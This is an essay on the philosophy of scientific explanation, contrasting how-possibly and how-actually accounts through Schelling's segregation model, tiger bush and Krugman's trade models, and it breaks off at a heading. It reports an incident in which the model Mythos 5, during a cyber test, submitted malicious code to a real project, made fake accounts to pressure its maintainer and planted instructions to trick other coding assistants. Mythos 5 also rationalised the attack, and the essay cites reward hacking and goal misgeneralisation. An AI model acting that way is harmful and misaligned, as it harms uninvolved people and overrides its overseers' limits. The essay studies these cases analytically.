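# Whether a Theoretical Model Showing a Possible Outcome Explains an Actual System's Behaviour

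## Explaining how something could happen and explaining why it did

Scientists often learn about a complicated thing by studying a simpler one. Engineers test small wooden cars in wind tunnels, and economists work out what perfectly informed traders would do. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, prove theorems about idealised decision-makers and deliberately build small systems that misbehave. Such work can show that an AI system with a harmless objective could come to act harmfully. How much we can infer from this about a particular AI system that has been trained and put to use is a question for the philosophy of science as much as for computing. Philosophers were already debating the general form of this question in the 1950s.

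In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found that one of its tests had gone wrong. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, a language model (an AI system trained on text) that could also operate a computer in this test, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did then. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic. In the worst run, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the system submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to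 trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", and the transcript fits two explanations. The system may have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, in which case it would have stopped if it had had better information. It could also have been engaged in motivated reasoning, where a strong tendency to finish its task, learned in training, drove the attack and the remarks about personas were justifications that didn't affect what it did. When UK AISI first reported the incident in August, it could not yet say how far the system had believed it was in a fictional test. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because labelling real people more clearly would correct the mistake but wouldn't change the tendency.

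Each story is a how-possibly explanation, which shows how a behaviour could come about but leaves open whether it did come about that way. The investigators wanted a how-actually explanation, which identifies what produced the behaviour. An explanation answers a question about why or how something is so, and whether it is a good one depends a good deal on the question being asked.

Two terms help to describe how the stories differ. The mechanism of a behaviour is the parts, activities and organisation that together produce it. A difference-maker is a factor that would have changed the behaviour if it had been different. When a driver brakes to a stop, the connected pedal, fluid and brake pads form the mechanism. The driver's foot on the pedal is a difference-maker, but the colour of the car's paint is not. The system's information about the maintainer was a difference-maker if the story of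 the mistake is right, but it made little or no difference if the story of motivated reasoning is right.

In philosophy, a model is a simplified system that people study to learn about an actual system or behaviour, called the target. (Engineers also call trained networks "models", which is confusing in arguments about AI safety, where the trained network is usually the target.) Models are simplified by idealisation, which means deliberately leaving things out or describing them falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of the planets that omits nearly everything about them except their positions at each moment, and treats them as perfect spheres. Toy models are extremely idealised. They include only a handful of causal factors, distort even those, and usually predict poorly, so what people learn from them is disputed.

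### Hempel's laws and Dray's ladder

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and the particular circumstances, and so to show that it had to be expected. He set out this view in a 1942 paper on history and, with Paul Oppenheim, in "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*). Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have been used to predict the event, had it been considered in time. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gave the example of a jar lid loosening. Someone who knows that metal expands more than glass when heated, and that the jar's metal lid has just been under the hot tap, could have predicted that it would loosen.

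William Dray, a philosopher of history, objected in 1957. His chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How* starts from a baseball story in a magazine. A radio announcer reports that a long fly ball is going to hit high on the centre-field fence, then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot see how this was possible. The fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. This explanation uses no law about fielders and fly balls, and it leaves out why the fielder tried so hard. Learning about the ladder removes the listeners' reasonable presumption that the catch could not have happened.

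Dray called this explaining how-possibly, and contrasted it with explaining why-necessarily, which shows that the event had to happen. He expected the objection that the ladder is only one of the many necessary conditions a full explanation would list, and replied that anyone who demands the rest has changed the question. He granted that it always makes sense to ask why something happened after learning how it was possible, but that the reverse does not hold.

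This seems right as an observation about the questions people ask, but Dray's example also establishes that the fielder climbed a ladder to the platform. It leaves out only the causes that would make the catch predictable. Later philosophers extended "how-possibly" to cover accounts that nobody has checked, or that everybody knows are partly false, and this wider sense fits theorems and toy models. A theorem can rebut the presumption that a harmless objective guarantees harmless behaviour, even if nobody has checked whether any actual system works the way the theorem describes.

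### Two senses of "could"

"Could" has two relevant senses here. Something is epistemically possible if what we know about the actual world does not rule it out. Suppose floods have closed a railway line, but a woman waiting at the station has not heard. She can reasonably say that her brother could be on the 6.15, even though no train can run. Something is objectively possible if it could happen given certain laws or constraints, even if we know that it did not actually happen. A glass that stood all evening at the edge of a table could have fallen, although everyone in the room knows that it did not.

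Something can be objectively possible without being epistemically possible, and the reverse, but a speaker can move from one claim to the other without noticing. A proof that a certain kind of decision-maker would resist being switched off establishes an objective possibility under the proof's assumptions. Whether the same process may have happened inside Mythos 5 is a question of epistemic possibility, which depends on what anyone knows about Mythos 5 and can't be settled by more proofs.

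### Schelling's checkerboard

The standard example in the philosophical literature is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked what patterns can result when individuals consider the colour of their neighbours in choosing where to live. He worked by hand and told readers they could do the same with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper.

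Schelling scattered 138 pieces at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the other squares empty. The pieces were of two colours, in roughly equal numbers. A piece's neighbours are the pieces on the eight squares around it. In the main run, a piece moves if fewer than half of its neighbours are its own colour. It goes to the nearest empty square where at least half would be, with distance counted horizontally and vertically. Each move changes the neighbourhoods the piece leaves and joins, so pieces that did not have to move before may now have to. The run ends when no piece has to move.

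Pieces of one colour began with an average of 53% of their neighbours like themselves, and pieces of the other colour with 46%. By the end, these shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the opposite colour had risen from 13 to 54. This much separation was not needed to satisfy the pieces. A regular alternation of colours would have satisfied every piece, as would many other mixed patterns, but the moves did not lead to one. When Schelling changed the order in which pieces moved, the layout changed but the separation remained, and in one such run it was stronger.

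How much segregation Schelling's model produces depends on its details. When agents required about one-third of their neighbours to be like them, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike ones. A textbook computer version, Runestone Academy's *Segregation*, sets the requirement at 30% on a much larger grid, and most of its agents still end up in highly segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling warned that his samples were too small for serious generalisation. The qualitative result has held up better than any single number. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 variants of the rules and finds only three classes of outcome, which differ in how many abrupt shifts the overall pattern goes through as the settings change. The model's behaviour is therefore not peculiar to one rule for moving.

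Schelling's board, which does not represent an actual city, shows that marked separation can arise without a wish for it, so a map of segregated neighbourhoods is not enough to infer that residents wanted them. It does not show that the neighbourhoods of Chicago or Detroit came about in this way, as Schelling acknowledged. He had left out organised discrimination, legal and illegal, and the sorting of rich from poor, and he did not claim that individual choice accounted for more of the actual pattern than they did. Finding out what caused the pattern in a real city requires evidence about its residents' preferences, moves and mortgages, and researchers have since studied the question using survey and census data.

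One of Schelling's less famous runs bears more directly on rival explanations. He gave each piece a preference for three neighbours of its own colour and made it indifferent to the other colour. The resulting board was about as segregated as the one from the main run, with 38% of pieces having no neighbour of the opposite colour, compared with roughly 40% before. Someone shown only the two finished boards could not tell which rule had produced which. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns, and the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack poses a similar problem.

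### How a harmless objective can go wrong

The problem is especially acute for trained systems because nobody writes their behaviour down. A neural network is a large calculation governed by adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Developers run the network on an example, score the output with a formula called the objective, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model's initial objective is to predict the next fragment of text. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, a stage called post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, credit this stage with a growing share of recent improvements. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an answer or a series of actions, some procedure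 assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward shapes the weights, but this does not mean that the finished network represents the reward, let alone pursues it.

Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues, or acts as if it pursued, something its developers did not intend. This can happen even when the developers' objective is harmless, because they can rarely measure exactly what they want. They instead reward something measurable that usually goes along with it, and training then reinforces whatever earns the reward, including behaviour they did not want. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. The company's language models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI had trained them to offer a playful "Nerdy" personality, using a reward meant to encourage that style. In 76.2%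 of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures above answers to the same problem that did not. The reward was measuring something slightly different from the playfulness the developers wanted.

A network can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is accurate on every training example. Several goals may lead to the same actions throughout training, and so earn the same score, but lead to different actions in situations that training never covered. A network trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far end of the level, kept running to the far end after researchers moved the coin. The reward was already correct, so changing it would not have helped, but training on more varied levels might have.

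### Three things to explain about a trained system

Someone who asks why a trained system did something may want to know under what conditions the system behaves that way, which internal process produces the behaviour, or why training produced that process. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The Mythos 5 investigation made much more progress on the first question than on the other two.

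Järviniemi and colleagues established the conditions by intervention, which means deliberately changing one factor while holding the others fixed to see what it causes. During long tasks, Mythos 5 periodically summarised its work and continued from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let Mythos 5 continue with a simulated internet. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. After sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also inserted a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three samples out of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced the attacks, while the evidence about the maintainer had no effect on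 them that the experiment could detect.

This counts against the simple version of the mistake explanation. So does the pattern of the system's errors. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was itself an AI, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the system had simply been confused, its errors should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. However, the replays were in fact simulations, and a defender of the mistake explanation can argue that Mythos 5 picked up on this while it worked, whatever it answered when questioned. Because of this concern, the investigators left another language model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of the study. Motivated reasoning is the better-supported account of the internal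 process, but all of this evidence comes from what the system wrote and did, not from examining the computation inside the network.

The investigators conjectured that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this, because doing so would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the system. OpenAI had such information about its own language models when it investigated the goblins. It identified the reward responsible and tracked the habit through training as it spread, at nearly the same relative rate, to answers given without the Nerdy personality. But it did not say what inside the network connects a reward for playful prose to goblins in ordinary answers.

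## The view that a possible explanation is an unfinished one

Most people would call OpenAI's account of the goblins unfinished because it doesn't describe what happened inside the networks. Some philosophers would say the same of every how-possibly explanation. They think such an explanation proposes a possible cause, and starts to explain only when evidence shows that this cause actually operated.

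Hempel's theory leads naturally to this view. He and Oppenheim required the statements in an explanation to be true, and they regarded statements that met every other condition as only potentially explanatory. If someone says that Hempel's jar lid came loose because of the hot tap, when nobody had turned on the tap, the loosening still follows from the story, but the story does not explain why this lid came loose. Hempel's 1942 paper on history also described "explanation sketches", which only vaguely indicate the relevant laws and circumstances. Researchers have to fill in a sketch, and a good one suggests what evidence to look for.

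The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon treated the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as one of degree. Biologists can usually think of some advantage that a trait might have given an organism's ancestors. In *Adaptation and Environment* (1990), Brandon listed what they need to show that the trait evolved because of that advantage: evidence that selection took place, an ecological reason why the trait helped, evidence that offspring inherit it, and knowledge of how the population was divided and which form of the trait came first. Biologists have nearly all of this for the grasses that grow on metal-contaminated mine waste, where ordinary seedlings die and tolerant ones survive and pass on their tolerance. For most traits they have much less. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, quotes Brandon's conclusion that evidence for the postulated conditions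 moves an account along a continuum "until finally we count it as a how-actually explanation". David Resnik, also writing about biology, held in 1991 that a how-possibly explanation is one that lacks adequate empirical support, which it may acquire as science progresses.

The strongest argument for this view is that people do not ordinarily count a wrong explanation as an explanation. An investigator who lists four ways a plane could have crashed has not yet explained the crash, even if any one of them would have brought the plane down. The list is useful mainly because the investigator can check the wreckage for signs of each.

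Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in 2006 for a stricter standard, under which a model explains a behaviour only if it describes the mechanism that in fact produces it. One of his examples is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. They measured the electric currents crossing the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre, and fitted equations to how easily sodium and potassium passed through it. They could then use the equations to calculate the shape and speed of the impulse. But they did not know what in the membrane let the sodium and potassium through, and they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had had in mind. Craver therefore called their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes a pattern without explaining it. Biologists later identified the missing parts as proteins that open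 and close in response to voltage.

David Kaplan turned this standard into a rule in 2011. According to Bokulich, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism, and the relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. Kaplan added that more accurate and detailed models explain better. However, a model can gain detail without becoming more accurate.

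### Stripes in the desert

In semi-arid regions such as south-west Niger, plants grow in regular bands separated by bare ground. The bands look like a tiger's stripes from the air, so people call the vegetation tiger bush. The pattern occurs with many kinds of plants and soils, and local differences in the ground do not account for it. *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich 2014) traces how scientists have used simulations to explain the pattern.

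One family of simulations goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1952 he showed that two interacting substances can form a regular pattern from an almost uniform start if the one that promotes growth spreads more slowly than the one that inhibits it. In the vegetation version, plants help their close neighbours, for instance by shading the soil, and compete with more distant ones for water. A slightly thicker patch therefore grows thicker while the ground some way off goes bare, and beyond the bare strip there is enough water for another patch.

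Another family of models relies on differential flow, in which water moves quickly down a slope while plants spread slowly. Rain runs off the hard, bare ground and soaks in when it reaches vegetation. The plants at the upper edge of a band get most of the water, those further down get less, and below them the ground is bare again. This repeats down the hillside, which also produces stripes.

Simulations of both kinds can closely resemble the aerial photographs. That is a reason to prefer them to a simulation that produces no pattern, but it does not help researchers choose between them, because the photographs would look the same whichever process was responsible. To choose, researchers have to measure something on which the two accounts differ, such as how far the roots reach or where the rain goes after it lands.

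Bokulich also concludes, against Craver and Kaplan, that the more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism, the easier it is for them to establish that it is the actual one. For example, they may be confident that the plants create the stripes by improving conditions nearby and worsening them further away, but unsure whether roots or running water contribute more to this effect. They then have a how-actually explanation of the stripes in general terms, with several how-possibly explanations of the details nested inside it.

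### Two models by Krugman

Economics has similar cases. Traditional theories of trade held that countries trade because they differ, for example in how much land or machinery they have. But by the 1970s economists had documented a great deal of trade in which similar rich countries sold each other similar goods, such as cars. In 1979 Paul Krugman published a model of two countries that could be identical in tastes and technology. In the model, consumers like variety, and starting to make a product has a fixed cost, so each unit becomes cheaper the more a firm makes. When trade opens, each firm makes its own variety and sells it in both countries, so the countries trade even though neither has an advantage over the other.

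Krugman's model fitted the trade figures well, but the cause of the actual trade was still uncertain. Some economists suspected that much of the pattern came from customs categories that lumped different goods together. In 1995 Donald Davis showed that slight differences in technology could also produce two-way trade within an industry, without savings from large-scale production. On Brandon's view, Krugman's model was a strong candidate explanation in 1979, and it needed evidence about firms and their costs more than a closer fit to the trade figures.

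Krugman's 1991 model of economic geography has two regions, farmers who stay where they are, and factory workers who can move. Firms want to be near most of their customers, and the workers who follow them become customers too. If transport is cheap enough, savings from scale are large enough and manufacturing is a big enough part of the economy, the factories gather in one region. The regions start out alike, so a small head start decides which one gets the factories. Krugman gives an example in *Geography and Trade* (1991), where he traces the carpet industry of Dalton, Georgia, to a tufted bedspread that a teenager named Catherine Evans made as a wedding present in 1895. The model may explain why carpet-making concentrated somewhere, but explaining why it concentrated in Dalton also requires the history of the bedspread.

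Whether an explanation is finished therefore depends on the question. Similarly, a model of how networks learn to exploit badly measured rewards might explain why a language model developed a silly habit without explaining why the habit involved goblins.

### Schelling's mechanism in real cities

Researchers have had more than fifty years to test whether Schelling's possible explanation of segregation is an actual one, but surprisingly few have. Ubarevičienė, van Ham and Tammaru (2024), in *Fifty years after the Schelling's Models of Segregation*, reviewed 2,787 works that cite Schelling and found few that explicitly test the models on real residential segregation. Schelling's explanation also had a strong rival. According to Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, most social scientists attributed segregation mainly to housing discrimination,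 principally by whites, until the debates of the 1980s and 1990s.

A match between simulated and actual segregation is weak evidence here for the same reason as in Niger. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) cites Gilbert (2002), who found that many types of model produce realistic segregation, so researchers must check a model against individuals as well as whole cities. Clark had begun doing this in 1991, using American surveys that asked people what mix of neighbours they wanted. Their answers did not match Schelling's assumptions but still produced segregation in the model.

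In 2006 the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare challenged Schelling's model in an article that won three prizes. Schelling's pieces have a threshold, so a piece whose threshold is half stays where it is whether 50% or 90% of its neighbours are like it. Bruch and Mare thought it more realistic that people respond to small changes in that share. When they put gradual preferences into their simulation, segregation largely disappeared, and they concluded that Schelling's result depended on the threshold.

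van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce this, although they wrote the program twice, with different programmers and in different languages. In the simulation, a household picks home j from those available with probability

P(j) = exp(β·F(xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(β·F(xₖ)),

where xⱼ is the share of its own group around home j, F measures how much the household likes that share, and β is the weight of this preference relative to chance. If β is zero, households choose at random. If β is very large, they nearly always choose the home they like best. Bruch and Mare had concentrated on β = 1. At that setting, a household with Schelling's threshold picks a home below it 27% of the time, if half of the empty homes are below. They had also reported that larger values of β made little difference to gradual preferences, and this was wrong.

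A simplified version with two neighbourhoods shows why β matters so much. Let m be the share of white residents in one neighbourhood, with the other its mirror image, and let preferences be gradual, so that F(x) = x. The share in the next round is then

exp(βm) / [exp(βm) + exp(β(1 − m))].

An even split always reproduces itself, but each round multiplies a small departure from it by about β/2. The departure therefore shrinks when β is below 2 and grows when β is above 2. At β = 3, the neighbourhoods settle at about 93% one group. In the full simulation, with chance playing almost no part, van de Rijt and colleagues found more segregation with gradual preferences than with Schelling's threshold.

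Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, acknowledged an error in their code and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation, but they defended part of their argument. They said that with strong preferences the gradual rule only reaches high segregation faster, and that van de Rijt's team had stopped the simulation too early to see the threshold rule catch up. They also ran the simulation with answers from a 1992 Detroit survey, in which white respondents preferred whiter areas and Black respondents preferred mixed ones, and it produced high segregation. When they gave everybody the Black respondents' preferences, the index of dissimilarity, roughly the share of one group that would have to move to spread it evenly, fell to about 0.1. White residents' preferences were therefore a difference-maker in the simulation.

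This showed that surveyed preferences could be enough to segregate a simulated city, but not what had segregated Detroit. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a toy model can represent both a cause and an effect accurately and still give only a possible explanation of the effect. A city's residents might have exactly the surveyed preferences, yet be segregated because lenders and landlords had separated them before those preferences could influence where they lived.

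Later work looked for more specific evidence. Besides the checkerboard model, Schelling's 1971 paper contained a model in which people care only about the mix within their own neighbourhood, and a neighbourhood can "tip" from one group to the other. *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) combined both models in one framework. If people also care who lives in adjacent neighbourhoods, as in the checkerboard model, there should be large racial clusters, with change concentrated at their edges; otherwise, clusters should arise only by chance. Census data for more than 100 American metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000 fitted the checkerboard model much better.

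Davis's team also re-examined an influential study that had found that Chicago neighbourhoods tipped in the 1970s once the minority share passed 5.7%, and that white population growth then dropped by about 30 percentage points. The 30-point drop combined white residents leaving parts of the city with white residents moving to new suburbs. The average tipping effect across all the metropolitan areas was only about 5%, even next to existing minority clusters, where most of the drastic change took place.

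This is the kind of comparison the tiger bush case calls for, since the two models predict change in different places. But both models are about preferences, and change would also have been concentrated at the edges if estate agents had steered Black buyers towards streets beside existing Black neighbourhoods.

Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*. When someone of a different race moved in, they compared the homeowners next door with those two or three doors away on the same side of the block. Schools, crime and the area's prospects are practically the same for both groups. Black homeowners next door were about 5% more likely to move than those further away, and white homeowners about 3%. New neighbours of the same race had no significant effect, and controlling for the newcomers' income did not change the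 result. The study looked at who left rather than who managed to buy, so discrimination against buyers is not a plausible explanation of the difference.

A neighbour's race is therefore an actual cause of some moves, which had not been established in 1971. The estimates are lower bounds, since people two doors away may react too, but they do not measure how much of a city's segregation comes from such moves. *Residential segregation in American cities* (Clark 1986) attributes 30–70% of racial separation to economic factors and concludes that no single factor can account for it, although critics objected that Clark had read the evidence selectively. Schelling's mechanism has moved much further along Brandon's continuum as an explanation of why some people move house than as an explanation of Chicago's segregation.

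### The link between model and target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan defines link uncertainty as the extent to which a model lacks evidence connecting it to its target. Sullivan argues that when Schelling published his model, nobody had evidence that personal preferences caused segregation in actual cities, so the model could explain only how segregation was possible. If all segregation had turned out to result from institutional racism, the model would not have explained any of it. Even after researchers learn that people have such preferences and act on them, they still need the model to see how mild preferences add up to a divided city.

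Sullivan is mainly concerned with neural networks that scientists use as models. One such network, Deep Patient, predicts illnesses including schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records, but nobody can follow in detail how it does so. (Here the network is the model and the patients are the target, whereas in AI safety the network is usually the target.) Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to doctors learning from the network why patients fall ill is weak evidence connecting its patterns to the causes of disease, rather than its opacity, as many people assume. Similarly, people can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing the path of a particular coin or the programming language used.

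Critics have replied that explanatory understanding requires more knowledge of the network than this. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats such networks as phenomenological models, the category in which Craver put Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. But the argument also applies to transparent models, where it is harder to dispute. A theorem about resisting shutdown can be perfectly transparent and still have very high link uncertainty when someone applies it to a particular language model.

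Making a model more realistic can still leave link uncertainty. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation of Chicago based on the 2010 census, in which 19,235 weighted agents of 241 household types stand for 2,654,858 residents. It is far more detailed than a model made with pennies and nickels on a sheet of paper, since the households consider schools, safety, transport, cost and social ties as well as their neighbours' race. The experimenters disturb the city's racial pattern and see whether the households restore it. Even a perfect return to the actual pattern would not establish the cause, because, as *SocioVerse2* acknowledges, very different reasoning by individuals can produce the same overall index. Each added detail is also another assumption that could be false. Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *The explanatory potential of artificial societies*, argued that simulated societies often cannot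 provide full explanations, because researchers have not validated them or cannot.

Craver could reply that he asked for correct details, and that nobody can tell whether a detail is correct without evidence. This is a fair reply, but it implies that evidence, rather than added detail, turns a possible explanation into an actual one. Detail matters in its own right only when someone asks about the details, as when an ecologist wants to know whether roots or running water make the stripes.

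This objection doesn't affect Brandon and Resnik's version of the view, which never relied on detail. It does suggest a correction to Brandon's continuum, because more evidence doesn't always move an account along it. Another thousand photographs of tiger bush, for example, would not strengthen the case for roots over running water. Evidence moves an account along only if it would probably have been different had a rival cause been at work. Even a small difference can count, such as whether a new neighbour is next door or two doors down. Dray, and more recently the philosopher of biology Patrick Forber, would object to the continuum itself, since they hold that a how-possibly explanation answers a different kind of question.

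## The view that showing possibility answers a question of its own

Dray returned to the fielder's ladder in 1968 and gave a stricter account of what it explained. According to Verreault-Julien's *Understanding With Models*, Dray held that a how-possibly explanation identifies a condition necessary for the event. He also required that the condition actually hold. If the listeners had merely guessed that there was a ladder, they would have had only what Dray called a "possible explanation how-possibly".

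Dray's account is too strict. The fielder could have climbed onto a parked van instead, so even the ladder was not necessary. The account also excludes Schelling's checkerboard, which most philosophers treat as a standard case. People in 1971 already accepted that segregation could happen, but doubted that anything short of strong prejudice could cause it. Schelling also had not shown that the conditions on his board were necessary for segregation or that they held in any city.

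In 2010 Patrick Forber kept Dray's separation of the two questions but changed what counts as an answer to the first. On Forber's view, a researcher starts from some assumptions and works out, often by simulation, which outcomes they allow. A biologist might assume the known laws of inheritance and a certain population size, and find several routes by which a gene could become common. Each route is a how-possibly explanation, and finding out which one a real population took is a separate, empirical task. Forber calls these explanations local if the assumptions describe a particular population, and global if they describe an idealised one. Pearson (2018) explains in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* that a global explanation is complete once the researcher has shown that the outcome is consistent with the assumptions. The researcher never set out to say what happened in a particular population,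 so leaving that out is not a defect.

Pearson thinks biology contains other complete how-possibly explanations. Biologists sometimes want to know whether a general approach to a problem is suitable, much as an investor can decide to take large risks before choosing any shares. Pearson argues that Wilhelm His answered such a question in the nineteenth century with simple physical models of developing animals.

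Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, locates the difference in what the two kinds of explanation claim. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q". A how-possibly explanation has the form

◇(p because q),

where the diamond means "it is possible that". In Schelling's case, p is a segregated city and q is a mild preference for similar neighbours. The model is not itself the explanation on this account. It is evidence for the claim, as a fingerprint is evidence that someone was in a room.

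The formula helps show why a possible explanation need not be an unfinished version of an actual one. Suppose historians proved that lenders and landlords had caused all the segregation in Chicago. The claim that Chicago is segregated because of mild preferences would then be false, and on Brandon's continuum the account would have failed. But it would still be true that a city could become segregated because of mild preferences, provided that "could" refers to objective possibility, since the historians' evidence would rule out epistemic possibility.

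Verreault-Julien does not separate the two kinds of explanation as sharply as Dray and Forber do. An actual explanation always implies the possible one, and evidence too weak to establish the actual explanation can be enough to establish the possible one. Verreault-Julien also leaves open whether a how-possibly explanation should be called an explanation. Someone who asks what caused the financial crisis of 2007–8, and is told that bankers' greed possibly caused it, has not learned what they wanted to know. But a regulator who had believed that only fraud could cause such a crisis might learn a good deal from the same answer.

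### Cooperation without neighbourhoods

A claim that one thing is necessary for another covers possible cases as well as actual ones, so a possible case that exists nowhere can refute it. For example, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen (2002) asked in *Beyond Geography* whether self-interested individuals can keep cooperating without the overlapping neighbourhoods of a small town. In earlier simulations, playing with nearby partners promoted cooperation because cooperators formed clusters and met fewer of the players who would exploit them. If cooperation needed such clusters, people who dealt mainly with distant strangers by computer might stop cooperating.

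The simulated agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player therefore always scores more by defecting, although two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish defection.

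There were 256 agents, each with four partners. An agent's strategy consisted of three probabilities: of cooperating on the first move, after the partner had cooperated, and after the partner had defected. In each period, every agent played two games of four moves with each partner. It then copied its most successful partner's strategy if that partner had done better than it had. Agents sometimes misjudged who had done better, and random changes to the probabilities introduced new strategies. Each run lasted 2,500 periods, and Axelrod's team did 30 runs for each of three ways of pairing the agents:

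- On a grid, agents played those next to them, so neighbourhoods overlapped.
- With temporary random partners, the program drew new partners for everyone each period.
- With persistent random partners, the program drew partners once and kept them for the whole run.

The average score began at about 2.25 points per move, and the team counted a population as successful if it reached 2.3.

| Pairing | Average score, last 1,000 periods | Successful runs | Average periods to reach 2.3 | Share of later periods above 2.3 |
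| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 2.557 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 99.7% |
| Temporary random | 1.098 | 1 of 30 | 1,923 | 0% |
| Persistent random | 2.575 | 30 of 30 | 26 | 99.5% |

Agents with persistent random partners had neighbourhoods that hardly overlapped, yet they cooperated as well as agents on the grid. On a large grid, 16 agents are exactly four steps away from any agent. In a large random network there are about 4 × 3³ = 108, because two partners rarely have another partner in common. Overlapping neighbourhoods are therefore not necessary for cooperation among agents of this kind. One case of lasting cooperation would have been enough to establish this, even though no actual town or company pairs people as the program did.

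The two random arrangements differed only in whether partners stayed together, so lasting partnerships made a difference to cooperation in the simulation. Some other rule might have sustained cooperation without them, so the result does not show that they are necessary. Axelrod and colleagues also concluded that social capital, meaning the networks and trust that help a society to work, can flourish online as long as the networks are stable. This goes beyond what they tested, because their agents could not change their names or leave a partner they had cheated, as people on the internet can.

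### Learning from models that may resemble nothing

Philosophers usually judge a model by how well it represents its target. *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (Grüne-Yanoff 2013) argues that people can learn about the world even from a model that nobody has shown to resemble anything in it. Grüne-Yanoff had earlier called such models minimal, with economics mainly in mind, though in physics a minimal model is one that leaves out details that make no difference. On this account, people learn from a model when it justifies changing their confidence in a hypothesis about the world, including a hypothesis about what is possible or necessary. For example, a policymaker who learns that segregation doesn't require racist preferences may stop expecting that changing racist attitudes will be enough to end it.

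A model that fails can also be informative. In 2002, Robert Axtell and colleagues tried to reproduce the population history of a Native American settlement in the south-western United States. They used data on soil and weather, and tried many rules for how households would respond to their harvests. The actual inhabitants all eventually left, but none of the rules made everyone leave in the model. Grüne-Yanoff takes this as a reason to think that harvests alone could not have emptied the settlement, and that a better model would have to include social or cultural influences. The failure is weaker evidence than a success would be, since an untried rule might have worked.

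Roberto Fumagalli objected that if a model has no connection to the world, nothing about it can justify changing one's mind about the world. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) argues that people can learn about a real target from such a model only by adding information or assumptions about the target. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016) adds that redefining "minimal" does not help. If a minimal model is merely one whose resemblance to a target nobody has yet determined, it is trivial that people can learn from some of them.

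Grüne-Yanoff had already granted part of this in 2013, writing that people learn from a model together with their background knowledge. Schelling's result would concern only coins if nobody knew that people move house and often dislike being in a minority. But this knowledge does not make the model redundant, because plenty of people knew both facts before 1971 without having worked out what happens when many households act on that dislike at once. People need the model because their powers of reasoning are limited; as Grüne-Yanoff says, a being with unlimited powers of reasoning would not need it.

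Grüne-Yanoff is right that a model helps to show that an outcome is possible, though it does not do so alone, as Fumagalli points out. The question for each model is which background beliefs connect it to the world and how well supported they are. Few people dispute that families move house, for example, but it is much more controversial whether a neural network trained on trillions of words resembles the decision-maker in a theorem.

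### Knowing that and knowing how

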